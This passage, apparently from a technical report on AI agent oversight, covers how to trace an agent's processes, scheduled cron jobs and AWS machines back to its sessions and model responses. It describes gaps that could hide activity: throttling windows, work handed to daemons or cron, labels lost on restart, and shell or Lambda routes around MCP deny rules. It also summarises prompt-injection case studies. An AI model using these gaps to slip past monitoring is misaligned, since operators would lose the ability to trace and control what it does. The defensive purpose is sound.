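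The SPADE result doesn't show how much the audit system alone would lose. Starting 50,000 processes in rapid succession is also a harsh test. Most agents start far fewer, but a large build or test run can produce comparable bursts. An operator can repeat the measurement by starting a known number of processes in the sandbox and counting the entries. If 10,000 processes produce 9,700 entries, the loss at that start rate is 3%.

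*Event throttling* describes an optional limit on how many events Tetragon reports from each cgroup. When a cgroup exceeds the limit, Tetragon stops reporting its process starts and exits until the rate has stayed below the limit for five seconds. In the sample log, 12 seconds pass between the markers that show throttling starting and stopping. A script that launched thousands of trivial processes could hide an important one in such a gap, deliberately or by accident. The markers name the cgroup, so an investigator at least knows which session's record is incomplete. Tetragon also counts events that the kernel failed to send and events it dropped because a buffer was full.

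A recorded command line can be false because some recorders read a system call's arguments from the program's own memory, where another thread can change them before the kernel uses them. Of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, 282 take at least one argument that can be changed this way, including the one for exec. Programs attached to the LSM interface avoid this problem because they run after the kernel has made its own copy of the arguments. Hostile code can block recorders based on `ptrace`, a debugging facility, by attaching its own tracer first, since a process can have only one.

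### Sharing a host and separating tool calls

Giving each session its own sandbox takes time and memory. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran 144 software engineering tasks with Claude Code in Podman containers. Starting the container and agent took 31% to 48% of each task's total time, mostly because Podman had to adjust file ownership in images that averaged 3.5 GB. Smaller images or sandboxes started in advance would reduce this startup time. The agent software used about 185 MB of memory when idle, or about 12 GB for 64 sessions, but any setup that runs one harness per session needs most of that memory.

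Sandbox costs have become more noticeable as models have become cheaper. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that CPU and memory for sandboxes made up 16.4% of the total cost of running GPT-6 Sol on a set of command-line tasks, and 74.2% for the cheaper GPT-6 Luna. Much of that capacity is idle while the agent waits for the model.

Operators can share the idle capacity without mixing sessions in one sandbox. TideSand runs many containers on one host, each with its own cgroup, and schedules their tool calls so that they don't compete. It completed 3.8 to 10 times as many tasks as a system that reserved full resources for every sandbox. But when a host is overloaded, TideSand may stop a sandbox during a tool call, restore it to an earlier state and rerun the call. The harness's log would then show one call, while the process log would show two attempts. Restoring the sandbox can't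 undo a request already sent outside it, so if `collect.py` had launched its machines before the interruption, the second attempt could launch two more. The process log therefore needs an attempt number for each call.

| Arrangement | Traces a process to its session | Traces a process to its tool call | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sessions in one sandbox, no separate cgroups | Only through the process tree | Only through the process tree | One lost event can break the link |
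| Several sessions on one host, one cgroup each | Yes | Only through the process tree | Needs a launcher that sets the group first |
| One container per session | Yes | Only through the process tree | Start-up time and storage for images |
| One microVM per session | Yes | Only through a recorder inside it | A second kernel for every session |
| Any of these with a cgroup per tool call | Yes | Yes, for processes the call starts directly or through children | Needs a change to how commands start |

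*AgentCgroup* shows one way to create a cgroup for each call. It puts a wrapper around `bash` that creates a child cgroup, moves the command into it, records peak memory and run time, and removes the cgroup when the command ends. The agent needs no changes. Bash accounted for 98.8% of tool time in the runs with one model and 80.6% with the other, so the wrapper covers most of that time. Zheng and colleagues built it to control memory use, and several details need attention if an operator uses it for attribution.

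The kernel does not remove a cgroup that contains a live process, so the wrapper's clean-up would fail for the call that started the polling script. An operator should log that failure, because it is an immediate sign of a background process and needs no separate check. The wrapper names groups by process ID and time, so there must also be a record of which of the harness's tool calls each name belongs to. If `collect.py` itself runs `bash -c`, the wrapper may create another group, as if the agent had made a new tool call.

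Docker normally makes the cgroup directory read-only inside a container, so the wrapper has to run on the host or get additional rights. Generated code with those rights could change its own label.

Separate cgroups also help the egress proxy trace a connection to a tool call. Looking up the source port identifies the process behind the connection, and that process's cgroup identifies the tool call, so there is no need to rebuild the process tree.

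### Work that leaves the group

A process inherits its labels from the process that forked it. If generated code uses a program outside the sandbox to start a process, the new process inherits that program's labels instead of the generated code's. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) identifies this as a weakness of existing methods and proposes labelling files and sockets as well as processes.

| Where the work goes | What the session's own records contain | What appears elsewhere |
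|---|---|---|
| A container daemon on the host | A short client process and a connection to the daemon | A container that no session owns |
| A service manager | A short command that contacts the manager | A process in a service's cgroup, with the manager as its parent |
| A scheduler outside the sandbox | A changed file or a short command | A process that starts later with the scheduler as its parent |
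| A shared tool server | A request to the server | Activity by a process that started before the session |
| Another machine | A remote login program and a network connection | A new login there, with unrelated process IDs |

In every case, the session's process log looks complete because the client starts, exits successfully and leaves nothing in the cgroup. `populated 0` therefore doesn't prove that the work has ended, and `cgroup.kill` wouldn't stop any that is still running.

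A lineage gap appears as a process or container that belongs to no known session. On a host used only for agents, an operator can list the few system services that should be there and investigate everything else. If a daemon started the process or container, its log may identify the client that requested it. A shared tool server is the hardest case because it may not start a new process, and only its request log can separate one session's work from another's.

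Keeping the work inside the sandbox is easier. Most sandboxes don't need access to the host's container daemon or service manager, so an operator can leave those connections out. If an agent needs to build and run containers, a daemon inside the session's microVM can do it, and everything that daemon starts stays within the session. Any other machines the agent uses need their own recorders.

### What process records recover

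Process records can account for six of the 20 effects in the worked example, the same six that the proxy could not record.

| Setup | Workers (4) | Polling script (1) | Cron job (1) | Traced to the session | Traced to the tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process list after the call, several sessions per host, no grouping | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A cgroup per tool call, read once after the call, no event log | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
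| One container per session, exec events only, forked workers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| One container per session with fork, exec and exit events | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| The same, but cron runs outside the sandbox | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The figures for tool calls assume that the harness logs the shell it starts for each call, or that each call has its own cgroup. None of these setups can trace the cron job to the call that scheduled it, because the cron service, which started before the call, forks the job.

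An operator could trace all 20 effects to the session by combining the best of these setups with a proxy that decrypts all traffic and logs the IDs of new machines.

The cron job also makes reusing a sandbox risky. If the operator deletes the container when the agent finishes, the polling script dies and the job never runs. If the container goes back into a pool with its files intact, the job may run that night during another customer's session, and the process log will attribute it to that customer. Killing all processes between sessions would not prevent this.

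## Linking system events to the model response that caused them

Process records can trace the cron job in the worked example to the session, but not to the tool call that scheduled it or the model response that produced that call. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* leaves attribution to individual tool calls open, as a harder problem.

Two research tools, AgentSight (August 2025) and AgentLoupe (October 2026), try to make this link. Both capture the model's responses on the agent's machine, so they don't depend on the harness's log. AgentSight matches events to responses afterwards. AgentLoupe gives each exchange with the model a label in the kernel and passes that label on to the processes, files and network connections that follow.

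### How AgentSight matches events to responses

A program that uses HTTPS normally leaves encryption to a TLS (Transport Layer Security) library such as OpenSSL. The program passes readable text to the library's `SSL_write` function and gets decrypted text back from `SSL_read`. Zheng and colleagues attach eBPF programs to these two functions, so AgentSight reads each prompt just before encryption and each response just after decryption. This requires no proxy and no change to the agent. A response usually arrives in fragments, which AgentSight reassembles.

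Other eBPF programs record the system calls that start programs, open files and make network connections. A filter in the kernel keeps only events from the agent and its descendants. AgentSight then uses three signals to link an event to a response:

- Ancestry: the process behind the event descends from the agent.
- Time: the event happens within a short window after the response, set at between 100 and 500 milliseconds.
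- Shared arguments: a filename, web address or command in the response also appears in the arguments of the system call.

For the command `python3 collect.py`, all three signals usually agree. But if the user takes ten seconds to approve the command, even the shell starts after the time window has closed. If two subagents receive responses within the same half-second, the time signal is ambiguous in the same way the egress proxy is when tool calls overlap.

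The signals can also point to different responses. Suppose a worker contacts a supplier's website three seconds after the response that ran `collect.py`. The request falls outside the time window, but its ancestry leads back through the shell to that response. The supplier's address appears only in the earlier response that wrote the script, so the shared argument links the request to that earlier response. Both links are correct, but an investigator who wants to know why the agent chose that supplier needs the earlier response.

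Finally, AgentSight sends the matched events to a second language model, which describes anything suspicious and gives a confidence score.

### Tests of AgentSight

Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code on three tasks, running each task three times with AgentSight and three times without. The overhead was 3.4% for understanding a repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling, an average of 2.9%. The 4.9% overhead was a difference of only 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by more than that. Bao and colleagues later measured AgentSight on similar tasks, with five runs each, and their figures also average 2.9%.

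In one case study, hidden instructions on a web page led a coding agent to send a local file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model detected the attack. Merging the events makes the record easier to read but doesn't show whether the links are correct. Zheng and colleagues did not count wrong or missing links in any of their case studies.

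### How AgentLoupe passes labels on

AgentLoupe captures model traffic at the same TLS functions, but it recognises prompts and responses inside the kernel. Linux gives an eBPF program only 512 bytes of stack memory, so AgentLoupe searches for keywords that appear near the start of messages in OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats instead of interpreting whole messages. A separate program outside the kernel reassembles the full text.

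When a process sends a new, independent prompt, AgentLoupe assigns a number called a `chain_id` to the thread that sent it. This number is the label, and each new one is higher than the last. Bao and colleagues define how it spreads:

| Event | What AgentLoupe does |
|---|---|
| A labelled process starts a child | Gives the child the same label |
| A labelled process writes a file | Stores the label with the file's inode |
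| Another process opens or executes that file | Gives that process the file's label |
| A labelled process connects or sends a message through a socket | Stores the label with the socket |
| A process receives a message through a labelled socket | Gives that process the socket's label |

An inode is the kernel's record of a file. It is separate from the file's name, so renaming the file doesn't remove the label. Every event AgentLoupe reports includes a `chain_id`, so an investigator can collect related events by searching for that number.

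A chain may include more than one response. In one of the paper's case studies, a single "session chain" contained five interactions with the model, so an investigator may still need the text or times within a chain to find the exact response.

### The cron entry in both systems

Suppose `collect.py` writes a script, `nightly.py`, and adds a cron entry that runs it at 02:00. The harness's thread has label 57 when it starts `collect.py`.

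| Time | Event | AgentSight | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The harness runs `collect.py` | Links the command to the response | `collect.py` inherits label 57 |
| 10:00:03 | `collect.py` writes `nightly.py` and the cron entry | Records the file activity of a descendant of the agent | Stores 57 with both files |
| About 10:01 | Cron reads the new entry | Discards the event | Gives cron label 57 |
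| 02:00 | Cron starts Python, which opens `nightly.py` | Discards the event | Gives the Python process label 57 |

Process ancestry can't link the job to the response because cron is not a descendant of the agent, and timing can't link them because they are 16 hours apart. AgentSight can't match them by filename because it has already discarded the job's events, and two different files can have the same name. AgentLoupe's label can still link them because it stays with the file after `collect.py` exits.

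AgentLoupe's link through cron is weaker than its link through `nightly.py` because of how cron works. According to the Linux manual page *cron(8)*, cron loads its entries into memory and checks every minute whether a job is due. Debian's *cron.8* adds that cron also checks each minute for changed files and reloads them, and that copies of cron run the jobs. Cron therefore receives label 57 about a minute after the file changes, and its children inherit the label. This would identify the source of a job even if the entry ran a standard program that the agent never touched. But an unrelated backup job that cron starts at 03:00 would inherit label 57 too. A process gets the label on `nightly.py`, by contrast, only by opening or running that file.

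The label can also disappear before the job runs. AgentLoupe keeps its labels in eBPF maps, which are tables in the kernel's memory. If the machine restarts, the cron entry remains on disk but the label is lost. *Agent-Warden* has a similar weakness, and one of its two storage methods also loses a file's label when the kernel removes the inode from its cache to free memory. The paper suggests storing labels in the file system's extended attributes, which survive a restart but would add overhead.

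*Agent-Warden* passes markers through files in much the same way. In tests on two types of processor, it reconstructed a chain through a renamed file in all 30 runs with each storage method. But its marker records only whether something is associated with a monitored agent, so it could show that an agent caused the cron job but not which response did.

### Tests of AgentLoupe

Bao and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, five times each, and compared the average completion times. They also tested AgentLoupe with label passing turned off, which separates the overhead of capturing events from the overhead of passing labels.

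| Task | Time with no tool | AgentSight | AgentLoupe, capture only | Full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 167.14 s | +4.5% | +1.7% | +4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | +2.5% | +3.1% | +8.0% |
| Compiling | 23.00 s | +1.7% | −0.1% | +7.7% |

Almost all the overhead for compiling came from passing labels on, probably because a compiler opens and writes many files. An operator whose agents run large builds should expect more overhead than one whose agents mostly wait for the model.

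In the paper's first case study, an agent scheduled a harmful job that ran after the agent had exited. AgentLoupe used 165 log entries to link the job's process and network connection to the interaction that had produced the script. In the second, one session planted an instruction in a file that agents read at startup, and a later session followed it. AgentLoupe used 126 log entries to connect the two sessions through the file.

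A language model then reviewed each trace and gave its own risk findings confidence scores of 0.95 and 0.90. These scores don't measure how often AgentLoupe's links are correct.

### Older work on provenance and labels

Researchers tracked information through files and processes long before AI agents. Whole-system provenance is a record of how information moves between all the processes, files and connections on a machine, from startup to shutdown. *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (Pasquier, Moyer and colleagues, 2017) describes CamFlow, a Linux system that builds this record as a graph.

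A simple graph would contain a loop when a process reads a file and then writes to it, because each would depend on the other. CamFlow avoids the loop by creating a new version of an object each time information flows into it. The process then depends on version 1 of the file, and version 2 depends on the process. According to *Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (2018), a missing event in such a graph can cut an important connection, and a false one can implicate a harmless process.

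Recording everything slowed CamFlow's test machine by 2% when it compiled the Linux kernel and by 11% in a test that imitated an email server. The slowdown reached 22% for one operation in the data store Redis. To record less data, CamFlow can instead start from a chosen file or process and follow only what flows out of it, marking each object it reaches with a number. This is close to what AgentLoupe does. Pasquier and colleagues warn that this record is incomplete. It is suited to finding where information went, but it may omit other sources that contributed to a result.

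Other systems use labels to enforce rules. HiStar and Flume, from the 2000s, could stop a process that had read secret data from passing it on, an approach called information-flow control. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to agents. For example, a rule can block network connections from any process that has read a password file.

An object in ActPlane can have several labels at once, and by default the labels only accumulate. If too many build up, the suggested remedy is to start a fresh subprocess, which clears the inherited labels. Clearing them would also remove the record of where the subprocess came from, which is needed for lineage. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane increased the run time of a set of replayed agent actions by 1.9% and that of a kernel build by 6.5%.

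AgentLoupe differs from the older systems mainly in that it starts a new label at a prompt, so it can separate parts of a session. A provenance graph that starts from the agent's process treats the whole session as one source.

### Dependency explosion

Labels become useless if nearly everything ends up with nearly every label. Researchers call this dependency explosion, or dependence explosion.

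Suppose 40 sessions run one after another on the same machine. Each reads a shared file of notes when it starts and adds a line before it ends. Under a simple rule, a session receives every label on the file when it reads it, and the file receives every label the session has when the session writes to it. The second session ends with two labels, the third with three and the last with 40. The sessions hold a total of 820 labels, of which only 40 are their own. If no session used anything from the notes, the other 780 are false links. Anything the last session writes also appears to come from all 40 sessions.

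*Combating Dependence Explosion in Forensic Analysis Using Alternative Tag Propagation Semantics* (Hossain, Sheikhi and Sekar) gives a real example. Bash, a common Linux shell, saves past commands in the file `.bash_history`. Each new shell reads this file and later writes to it, so every shell appears to depend on all the earlier ones.

A long-running process can cause the same problem without a shared file. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition*, by Lee, Zhang and Xu, describes a malicious download traced to a web browser that had made 225 connections, any of which could have been the source. Choosing the connection closest in time gave the wrong answer, because the browser was loading several pages at once and saved files after a delay. The paper's tool, BEEP, divides a program's run into units, such as the handling of one web page or one email. This reduced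 the graph for the attack from 354 links to 23.

BEEP finds these units by studying a program in training runs and then modifying it, which isn't practical for a script that runs once. But Lee and colleagues note that short programs seldom cause dependency explosion. The long-running process in an agent session is usually the harness. AgentLoupe divides the harness's work at each new prompt, much as BEEP divides a browser's work at each page.

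Besides starting a new label at each independent prompt, AgentLoupe has several rules to limit the spread:

- A label moves only through the events in the table of rules above, such as starting a child or opening a file.
- An older label cannot replace a newer one.
- A process that belongs to one session cannot take a label from another.
- Users can make labels expire after a set time and can exclude noisy sources.

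When AgentLoupe blocks a transfer, it still records a link between the two labels. In the shared-notes example, the last session would keep its own label, with a separate link to the file's label. This avoids accumulating 40 labels, but it may lose detail. If each write replaces the file's previous label, as the rules imply, the link leads only to the most recent writer. The line that influenced the last session may have come from a much earlier session, and the investigator would have to work back through the links to find it.

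Expiry involves a similar compromise. A one-hour limit would remove many false links, but it would also remove the link to the 02:00 cron job. Hossain and colleagues let labels on apparently harmless processes fade over time, which helped make the graphs of attacks about 35 times smaller without losing significant attacker activity. They assume an attacker who takes over a harmless process will use it soon afterwards. This assumption doesn't suit scheduled jobs, because cron can act on an instruction hours after reading it.

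Bao and colleagues acknowledge that AgentLoupe is still at risk of dependency explosion and that nobody has measured how often its labels create false links or miss real ones. Until someone does, an investigator can use a label to find a likely cause but should check the files and processes along the path before relying on it.

### Where the links end

Both tools depend on capturing the model's traffic. Some applications include their own copy of the TLS library, so eBPF programs attached to the system's copy capture nothing from them. Zheng and colleagues note in AgentSight's documentation that Claude Code and applications built on Node.js do this. AgentSight finds the right copy automatically when it launches the agent, but an operator who attaches it to a running Claude Code process has to give the program's location. AgentSight cannot capture model traffic from the code editor Cursor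 through eBPF, so it reads Cursor's own session files instead, which makes the record depend on the agent's log again.

AgentLoupe also needs the correct TLS functions for each agent. If it misses a prompt, the agent's processes may keep running with no label or with the label of an earlier prompt, which would be more misleading.

The harness and the generated code also need to run under the same kernel. In Anthropic's hosted service, the harness runs outside the sandbox. If the harness and sandbox are on different machines, or the sandbox is a microVM, the kernel that runs `collect.py` never handles the model's response. An operator could then have the harness send an identifier with each command and use it as the starting label, but neither paper describes this.

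A label in one machine's kernel doesn't travel to another machine. CamFlow can match packets recorded at both ends of a connection by their addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers, but both machines have to run it, and address translation between them complicates the matching. *HADES* (2024), a system for investigating attacks across company networks, warns that linking machines by network connections alone causes dependency explosion again, so it divides activity by login session instead.

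A shared database can create false links between sessions, even on one machine. Suppose one session changes the price of item 4471, and another later reads the price of item 12. The same server process handles both requests, so the second session can appear in a kernel record to depend on the first, even though they used different rows. If the server runs on another machine, neither tool can trace the requests across the network. Pasquier and colleagues point out that databases need to record which rows each operation used, and CamFlow lets applications add such details to its graph. For an agent, the database would also have to log the session ID with each query.

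Some file changes also go unlabeled, because a program can map a file into memory and edit it there without making a write call. *Agent-Warden* misses these edits, and AgentLoupe probably does too, because it labels files when it observes a write call.

In the worked example, AgentLoupe could trace the four workers, the polling script and the cron job to the chain that ran `collect.py`. It could also label the connections the workers opened, but it might not count all 12 requests. It couldn't trace the two virtual machines, because the connection to the cloud provider would have label 57 but the machines would start without it.

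## Tagging cloud credentials and machines by session

The cloud provider records which credential signed each launch request. If the operator gives every session its own credential, that record is enough to trace a machine to the session that launched it. This works for the two virtual machines in the worked example, which process records and kernel labels don't cover.

### Why the log contains the key owner's name

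The signature on an AWS request proves which key signed it, but not which person or program used the key. CloudTrail records the identity associated with the key in the `userIdentity` field, which AWS documents in *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. For a request signed with the long-lived key of a user account named `Alice`, the field contains the account type and the name `Alice`, whether Alice or an agent on her laptop signed the request.

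This is common with coding assistants. According to AWS, the assistants use whatever credentials the developer has set up locally, often the developer's own administrator credentials or a shared role. The build account's key causes the same confusion in the worked example.

A role is a set of permissions with no permanent key. A program allowed to use the role calls `AssumeRole` and receives temporary credentials, which AWS calls a role session. One agent session may use many role sessions. AWS notes that the log entries for later requests identify the role but not the user who assumed it, so replacing a shared key with a shared role is not enough. The operator also has to add a label when issuing the credentials.

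### Session names, source identity and session tags

`AssumeRole` accepts three kinds of label.

| Label | In log entries for later requests | If the credentials are used to assume a second role |
|---|---|---|
| Role session name | Yes, as part of the caller's identity | The caller chooses a new name |
| Source identity | Yes, for most actions | Stays the same, and the caller cannot change it |
| Session tags (up to 50) | Only in some | Pass on only if marked "transitive" |

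The source identity is the best place for the session ID because generated code cannot replace it. It can be 2 to 64 characters long and can include `+`, `=` and `@`, according to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*. Some companies already use it for a person's name. AWS's FinOps Agent, which analyses cloud spending, puts the user's ID there, according to *Monitoring and observability*. A company that wants both the person's name and the session ID can combine them, as in `maria+s-7f3a`.

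The role session name can identify the tool call. Session tags can hold other details for investigations or access rules, such as a customer number. AWS makes the tags available to access rules on every request, even when the log entry for that request omits them.

AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission* recommends including an agent's ID in the role session name when that agent starts a second agent by assuming the second agent's role. It also recommends separate roles for agents and people, with names that follow a pattern such as `agent-role-<agent-name>`. An investigator can then find agents' requests by role name when tags are missing.

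### Issuing credentials to a session

The first step is to keep long-lived keys out of the sandbox. Developers often have them in `~/.aws/credentials`, and old keys turn up in repositories, container images and `.env` files. If the sandbox runs on an AWS machine, the operator should also block its access to the instance metadata service, a local address that supplies credentials for the host's role. Requests signed with those credentials would identify only the host, which may be running dozens of sessions.

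The second step is to create an agent role that only the harness, or a separate credential service, can assume. The role's trust policy (the rule for who may assume it) can refuse any request that lacks the required tags or source identity. The policy must also grant the `sts:TagSession` and `sts:SetSourceIdentity` permissions.

Before the third tool call, the harness could then run:

```
aws sts assume-role \
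  --role-arn arn:aws:iam::111122223333:role/agent-sandbox \
  --role-session-name s-7f3a-call-03 \
  --source-identity s-7f3a \
  --tags Key=agent-session,Value=s-7f3a Key=customer,Value=c-1182 \
  --transitive-tag-keys agent-session customer \
  --duration-seconds 900
```

The reply contains an access key ID, a secret key and a token, all valid for 900 seconds, the shortest time AWS allows. The harness puts them in the environment of that one command. If a proxy signs AWS requests for the sandbox, the harness gives the credentials to the proxy instead.

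When each call gets its own credentials, the polling script keeps those of the third call, so anything it does on AWS at 10:05 still traces to that call. The script loses access after 15 minutes, which may unexpectedly interrupt a long job the agent meant to leave running. A script can also save its credentials to a file for a later call to use, so the session name is better evidence of the session than of the tool call.

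AWS refuses requests to change a source identity once it is set. A harness that runs under a developer's own role session may already have the developer's name as its source identity. If so, it cannot change it to `s-7f3a` and has to rely on the role session name and transitive tags, or obtain its credentials another way. If the harness itself runs under a role, AWS also limits the credentials it issues to one hour.

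### Joining the log entries

The `AssumeRole` call produces a CloudTrail entry. Shortened, it would look like this:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-04T09:59:59Z",
  "eventName": "AssumeRole",
  "requestParameters": {
    "roleSessionName": "s-7f3a-call-03",
    "sourceIdentity": "s-7f3a",
    "principalTags": {"agent-session": "s-7f3a", "customer": "c-1182"}
  },
  "responseElements": {
    "credentials": {"accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE7F3A03"}
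  }
}
```

If `collect.py` uses these credentials to launch a machine, CloudTrail adds a second entry:

```json
{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-04T10:00:03Z",
  "eventName": "RunInstances",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/agent-sandbox/s-7f3a-call-03",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLE7F3A03",
    "sessionContext": {"sourceIdentity": "s-7f3a"}
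  },
  "responseElements": {
    "instancesSet": {"items": [{"instanceId": "i-0a41c7e2EXAMPLE"}]}
  }
}
```

The second entry is enough to link the machine to the session and the tool call. It does not contain the customer number, which was a session tag. To find that, an investigator looks for the `AssumeRole` entry that issued the same access key ID. In Athena, AWS's service for searching stored logs with SQL, the query could be:

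```sql
SELECT later.eventtime, later.eventname, issued.requestparameters
FROM cloudtrail_logs AS later
JOIN cloudtrail_logs AS issued
  ON issued.eventname = 'AssumeRole'
 AND json_extract_scalar(issued.responseelements,
       '$.credentials.accessKeyId') = later.useridentity.accesskeyid
WHERE later.eventname = 'RunInstances'
```

This query can miss matches or return duplicates. CloudTrail sometimes leaves the access key ID blank for security reasons, so the investigator has to match on the role session name and the time the credentials were issued. When a role belongs to a different AWS account from the caller, both accounts log the `AssumeRole` call, so a search across both logs returns each match twice, with the same `sharedEventID`. AWS's sample `AssumeRole` entries put the tags in `principalTags` in one case and in a list called `tags` in another, so a search should check both.

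Suppose `collect.py` uses its credentials to assume a second role and names the new role session `backup`. The log entry for that call lists the caller's old access key ID and the new one returned in the reply. An investigator can trace the session back to the original credentials by matching key IDs from one entry to the next. Jesse Griggs of the security company Red Canary explains that defenders once relied mainly on this method, and that attackers have known ways to break the trail. With a source identity, the investigator doesn't need to follow the keys, because `s-7f3a` appears in the entries for both roles.

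When a session assumes a second role, its transitive tags carry over and appear in the log entry for that `AssumeRole` call as `incomingTransitiveTags`. AWS rejects a request to change an inherited tag's value. Session tags are not transitive by default, so any tag not listed in `--transitive-tag-keys` is lost at the first change of role.

Introducing a source identity can break existing software. When one role assumes another, both the caller's permissions and the second role's trust policy must allow `sts:SetSourceIdentity`, or the request fails. Testing each chain of roles that agents use can catch these failures before a source identity becomes compulsory.

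Amazon Detective, a paid investigation tool, automatically groups activity by role session, according to AWS's *Amazon Detective introduces IAM Role Session Analysis* (2020). An operator who issues new credentials for each tool call would still have to combine several role sessions into one agent session.

### Requiring a tag on each machine

A session tag marks the credentials but doesn't pass to a machine that someone launches with them. Without a tag of its own, the machine looks like any other in the account, and only the log connects it to the session.

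The operator can make AWS refuse untagged launches. These two statements belong in the permissions of the `agent-sandbox` role:

```json
[
  {
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:RunInstances",
    "Resource": ["arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*", "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*"],
    "Condition": {"StringEquals": {
      "aws:RequestTag/agent-session": "${aws:PrincipalTag/agent-session}"
    }}
  },
  {
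    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "ec2:CreateTags",
    "Resource": ["arn:aws:ec2:*:*:instance/*", "arn:aws:ec2:*:*:volume/*"],
    "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"ec2:CreateAction": "RunInstances"}}
  }
]
```

The first statement allows a launch only if the request gives the machine and its disks an `agent-session` tag with the same value as the tag on the credentials. A script therefore can't leave the tag out or use another session's ID. The second statement allows tagging only as part of a launch, so the script can't change the tag afterwards. The role needs another statement for the other things a launch uses, such as a disk image and a network. The tag requirement works only if the role has no broader permission that allows launches without it.

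Generated code won't include the tag unless the model's context contains the rule. Without the tag, the first attempt would probably fail with an authorisation error, and the agent might not work out why. An instruction that gives the tag's name and value avoids the problem.

Some operators may prefer to allow every launch and have a small program add the tag when the launch appears in CloudTrail. This works with scripts that don't set the tag, but each machine is untagged for a few minutes, and stays untagged if the program fails.

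### Finding and deleting what remains

With tags in place, one command lists a session's resources across many AWS services:

```
aws resourcegroupstaggingapi get-resources \
  --region us-east-1 \
  --tag-filters Key=agent-session,Values=s-7f3a
```

The search covers one region (a geographical group of data centres) at a time. A script could have used any region, so the operator has to repeat the search in each one or limit agents to a few regions with the condition `aws:RequestedRegion`. The results can include resources that no longer exist, so the operator should check each machine's state before assuming it is still running.

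The tag search is faster than the CloudTrail log, but it misses resources that were created without a tag, which the log includes. CloudTrail usually takes about five minutes to deliver an entry. If the log shows that the session created a resource and the tag search doesn't find it, either someone has deleted the resource or it never had a tag.

If the session created an Auto Scaling group, which keeps a chosen number of machines running, the operator has to delete the group before its machines. Otherwise, the group will launch replacements. Extra disks can remain after the machine they were attached to is deleted, so the rule above requires tags on disks as well.

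### Revoking a session's credentials

Stopping the sandbox doesn't cancel its credentials, and a script may have copied them to another machine. They work until they expire, which takes between 15 minutes and 36 hours depending on how the operator requested them, according to AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. AWS checks permissions at every request, so the operator can make the credentials useless sooner by adding a rule that denies everything.

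The AWS console has a button for revoking a role's temporary credentials. According to AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials*, it adds a rule called `AWSRevokeOlderSessions` that denies all requests from anyone who assumed the role before a given time. If 40 agent sessions share the role, all 40 lose access and have to obtain new credentials. The harness might also give new credentials to the session the operator was trying to stop.

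The source identity allows a narrower rule:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "*",
  "Resource": "*",
  "Condition": {"StringEquals": {"aws:SourceIdentity": "s-7f3a"}}
}
```

If the operator attaches this rule to `agent-sandbox`, it blocks the session from using that role but not from using any other role it has assumed. To block those too, the operator can put the rule in a service control policy, which sets limits for all member accounts in a company's AWS organisation. AWS describes this method for cutting off a single user by source identity or role session name.

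A policy change can take a few minutes to reach every AWS service, and a script can launch more machines in that time, so the operator should repeat the tag search after the change takes effect. The operator should first stop the harness from issuing credentials, then deny the source identity, and then list and delete resources.

A denied session can still regain access if its role allowed it to create a user account or a permanent access key, because the new key has no source identity and the rule doesn't affect it. Agents' roles should normally lack those permissions. The rule also doesn't stop machines that are already running or prevent them from using any role the session gave them.

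### AWS's markers for agent traffic

AWS adds markers of its own to some requests from agents. It runs several MCP servers that agents can use to call AWS services. When one of them passes on a request, AWS attaches two values that access rules can test, according to AWS:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true if the request came through any of these servers.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`.

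AWS adds the values itself, so the caller can't forge them. A company can use them to let developers delete stored files while stopping agents with the same credentials from doing so. In CloudTrail, the server's name appears in the fields `invokedBy`, `sourceIPAddress` and `userAgent`, replacing the sandbox's address, which an investigator might have used to find the session.

The markers show that a request came through an MCP server, but not which session sent it. In a sample from AWS, the main AWS server's own log entries contain an MCP session ID. That ID identifies a connection between the agent and the server, and an agent may open several, so the harness has to record which ones it opened.

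Companies that run their own MCP servers don't get the automatic markers. They can have the server assume a role with session tags, but the tags are only as trustworthy as the server's code.

#### Shell commands and scripts

In April 2026, AWS described the main limit of these markers. An agent with a shell can run `aws s3 rm`, or a Python script that calls AWS directly, without going through an MCP server. The request then carries neither marker, so a rule that blocks deletions through MCP does not block it. AWS recommends limiting the permissions of the underlying role, which apply on both routes, and considering whether the agent needs a shell at all.

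Generated code normally takes the unmarked route. `collect.py` would produce no markers whether it used the build key or credentials issued to its session. An operator who counts agent activity by searching for `invokedBy` would miss all of the script's activity.

#### Functions that run under their own role

The marker can also disappear after a request has gone through an MCP server. Pico's *AWS marked the agent traffic* gives an example using Lambda, AWS's service for running short functions. An agent forbidden to delete stored files through MCP asks the server to invoke a clean-up function instead. The function deletes the file under its own role, so the rule against deletions doesn't apply. Pico's company sells a product for tracking agents' behaviour, so it benefits from attention to the gap.

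AWS's documentation doesn't describe this case, but its definitions support the conclusion. The markers depend on forward access sessions, in which one AWS service calls another using the original caller's identity and permissions, as AWS's *Forward access sessions* (2025) explains. AWS defines `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` as present when an MCP service uses the caller's credentials to make a request. The MCP server's request ended when it invoked the Lambda function. Code inside the function makes its requests with the function's own credentials, which AWS marks with a different value, `lambda:SourceFunctionArn`.

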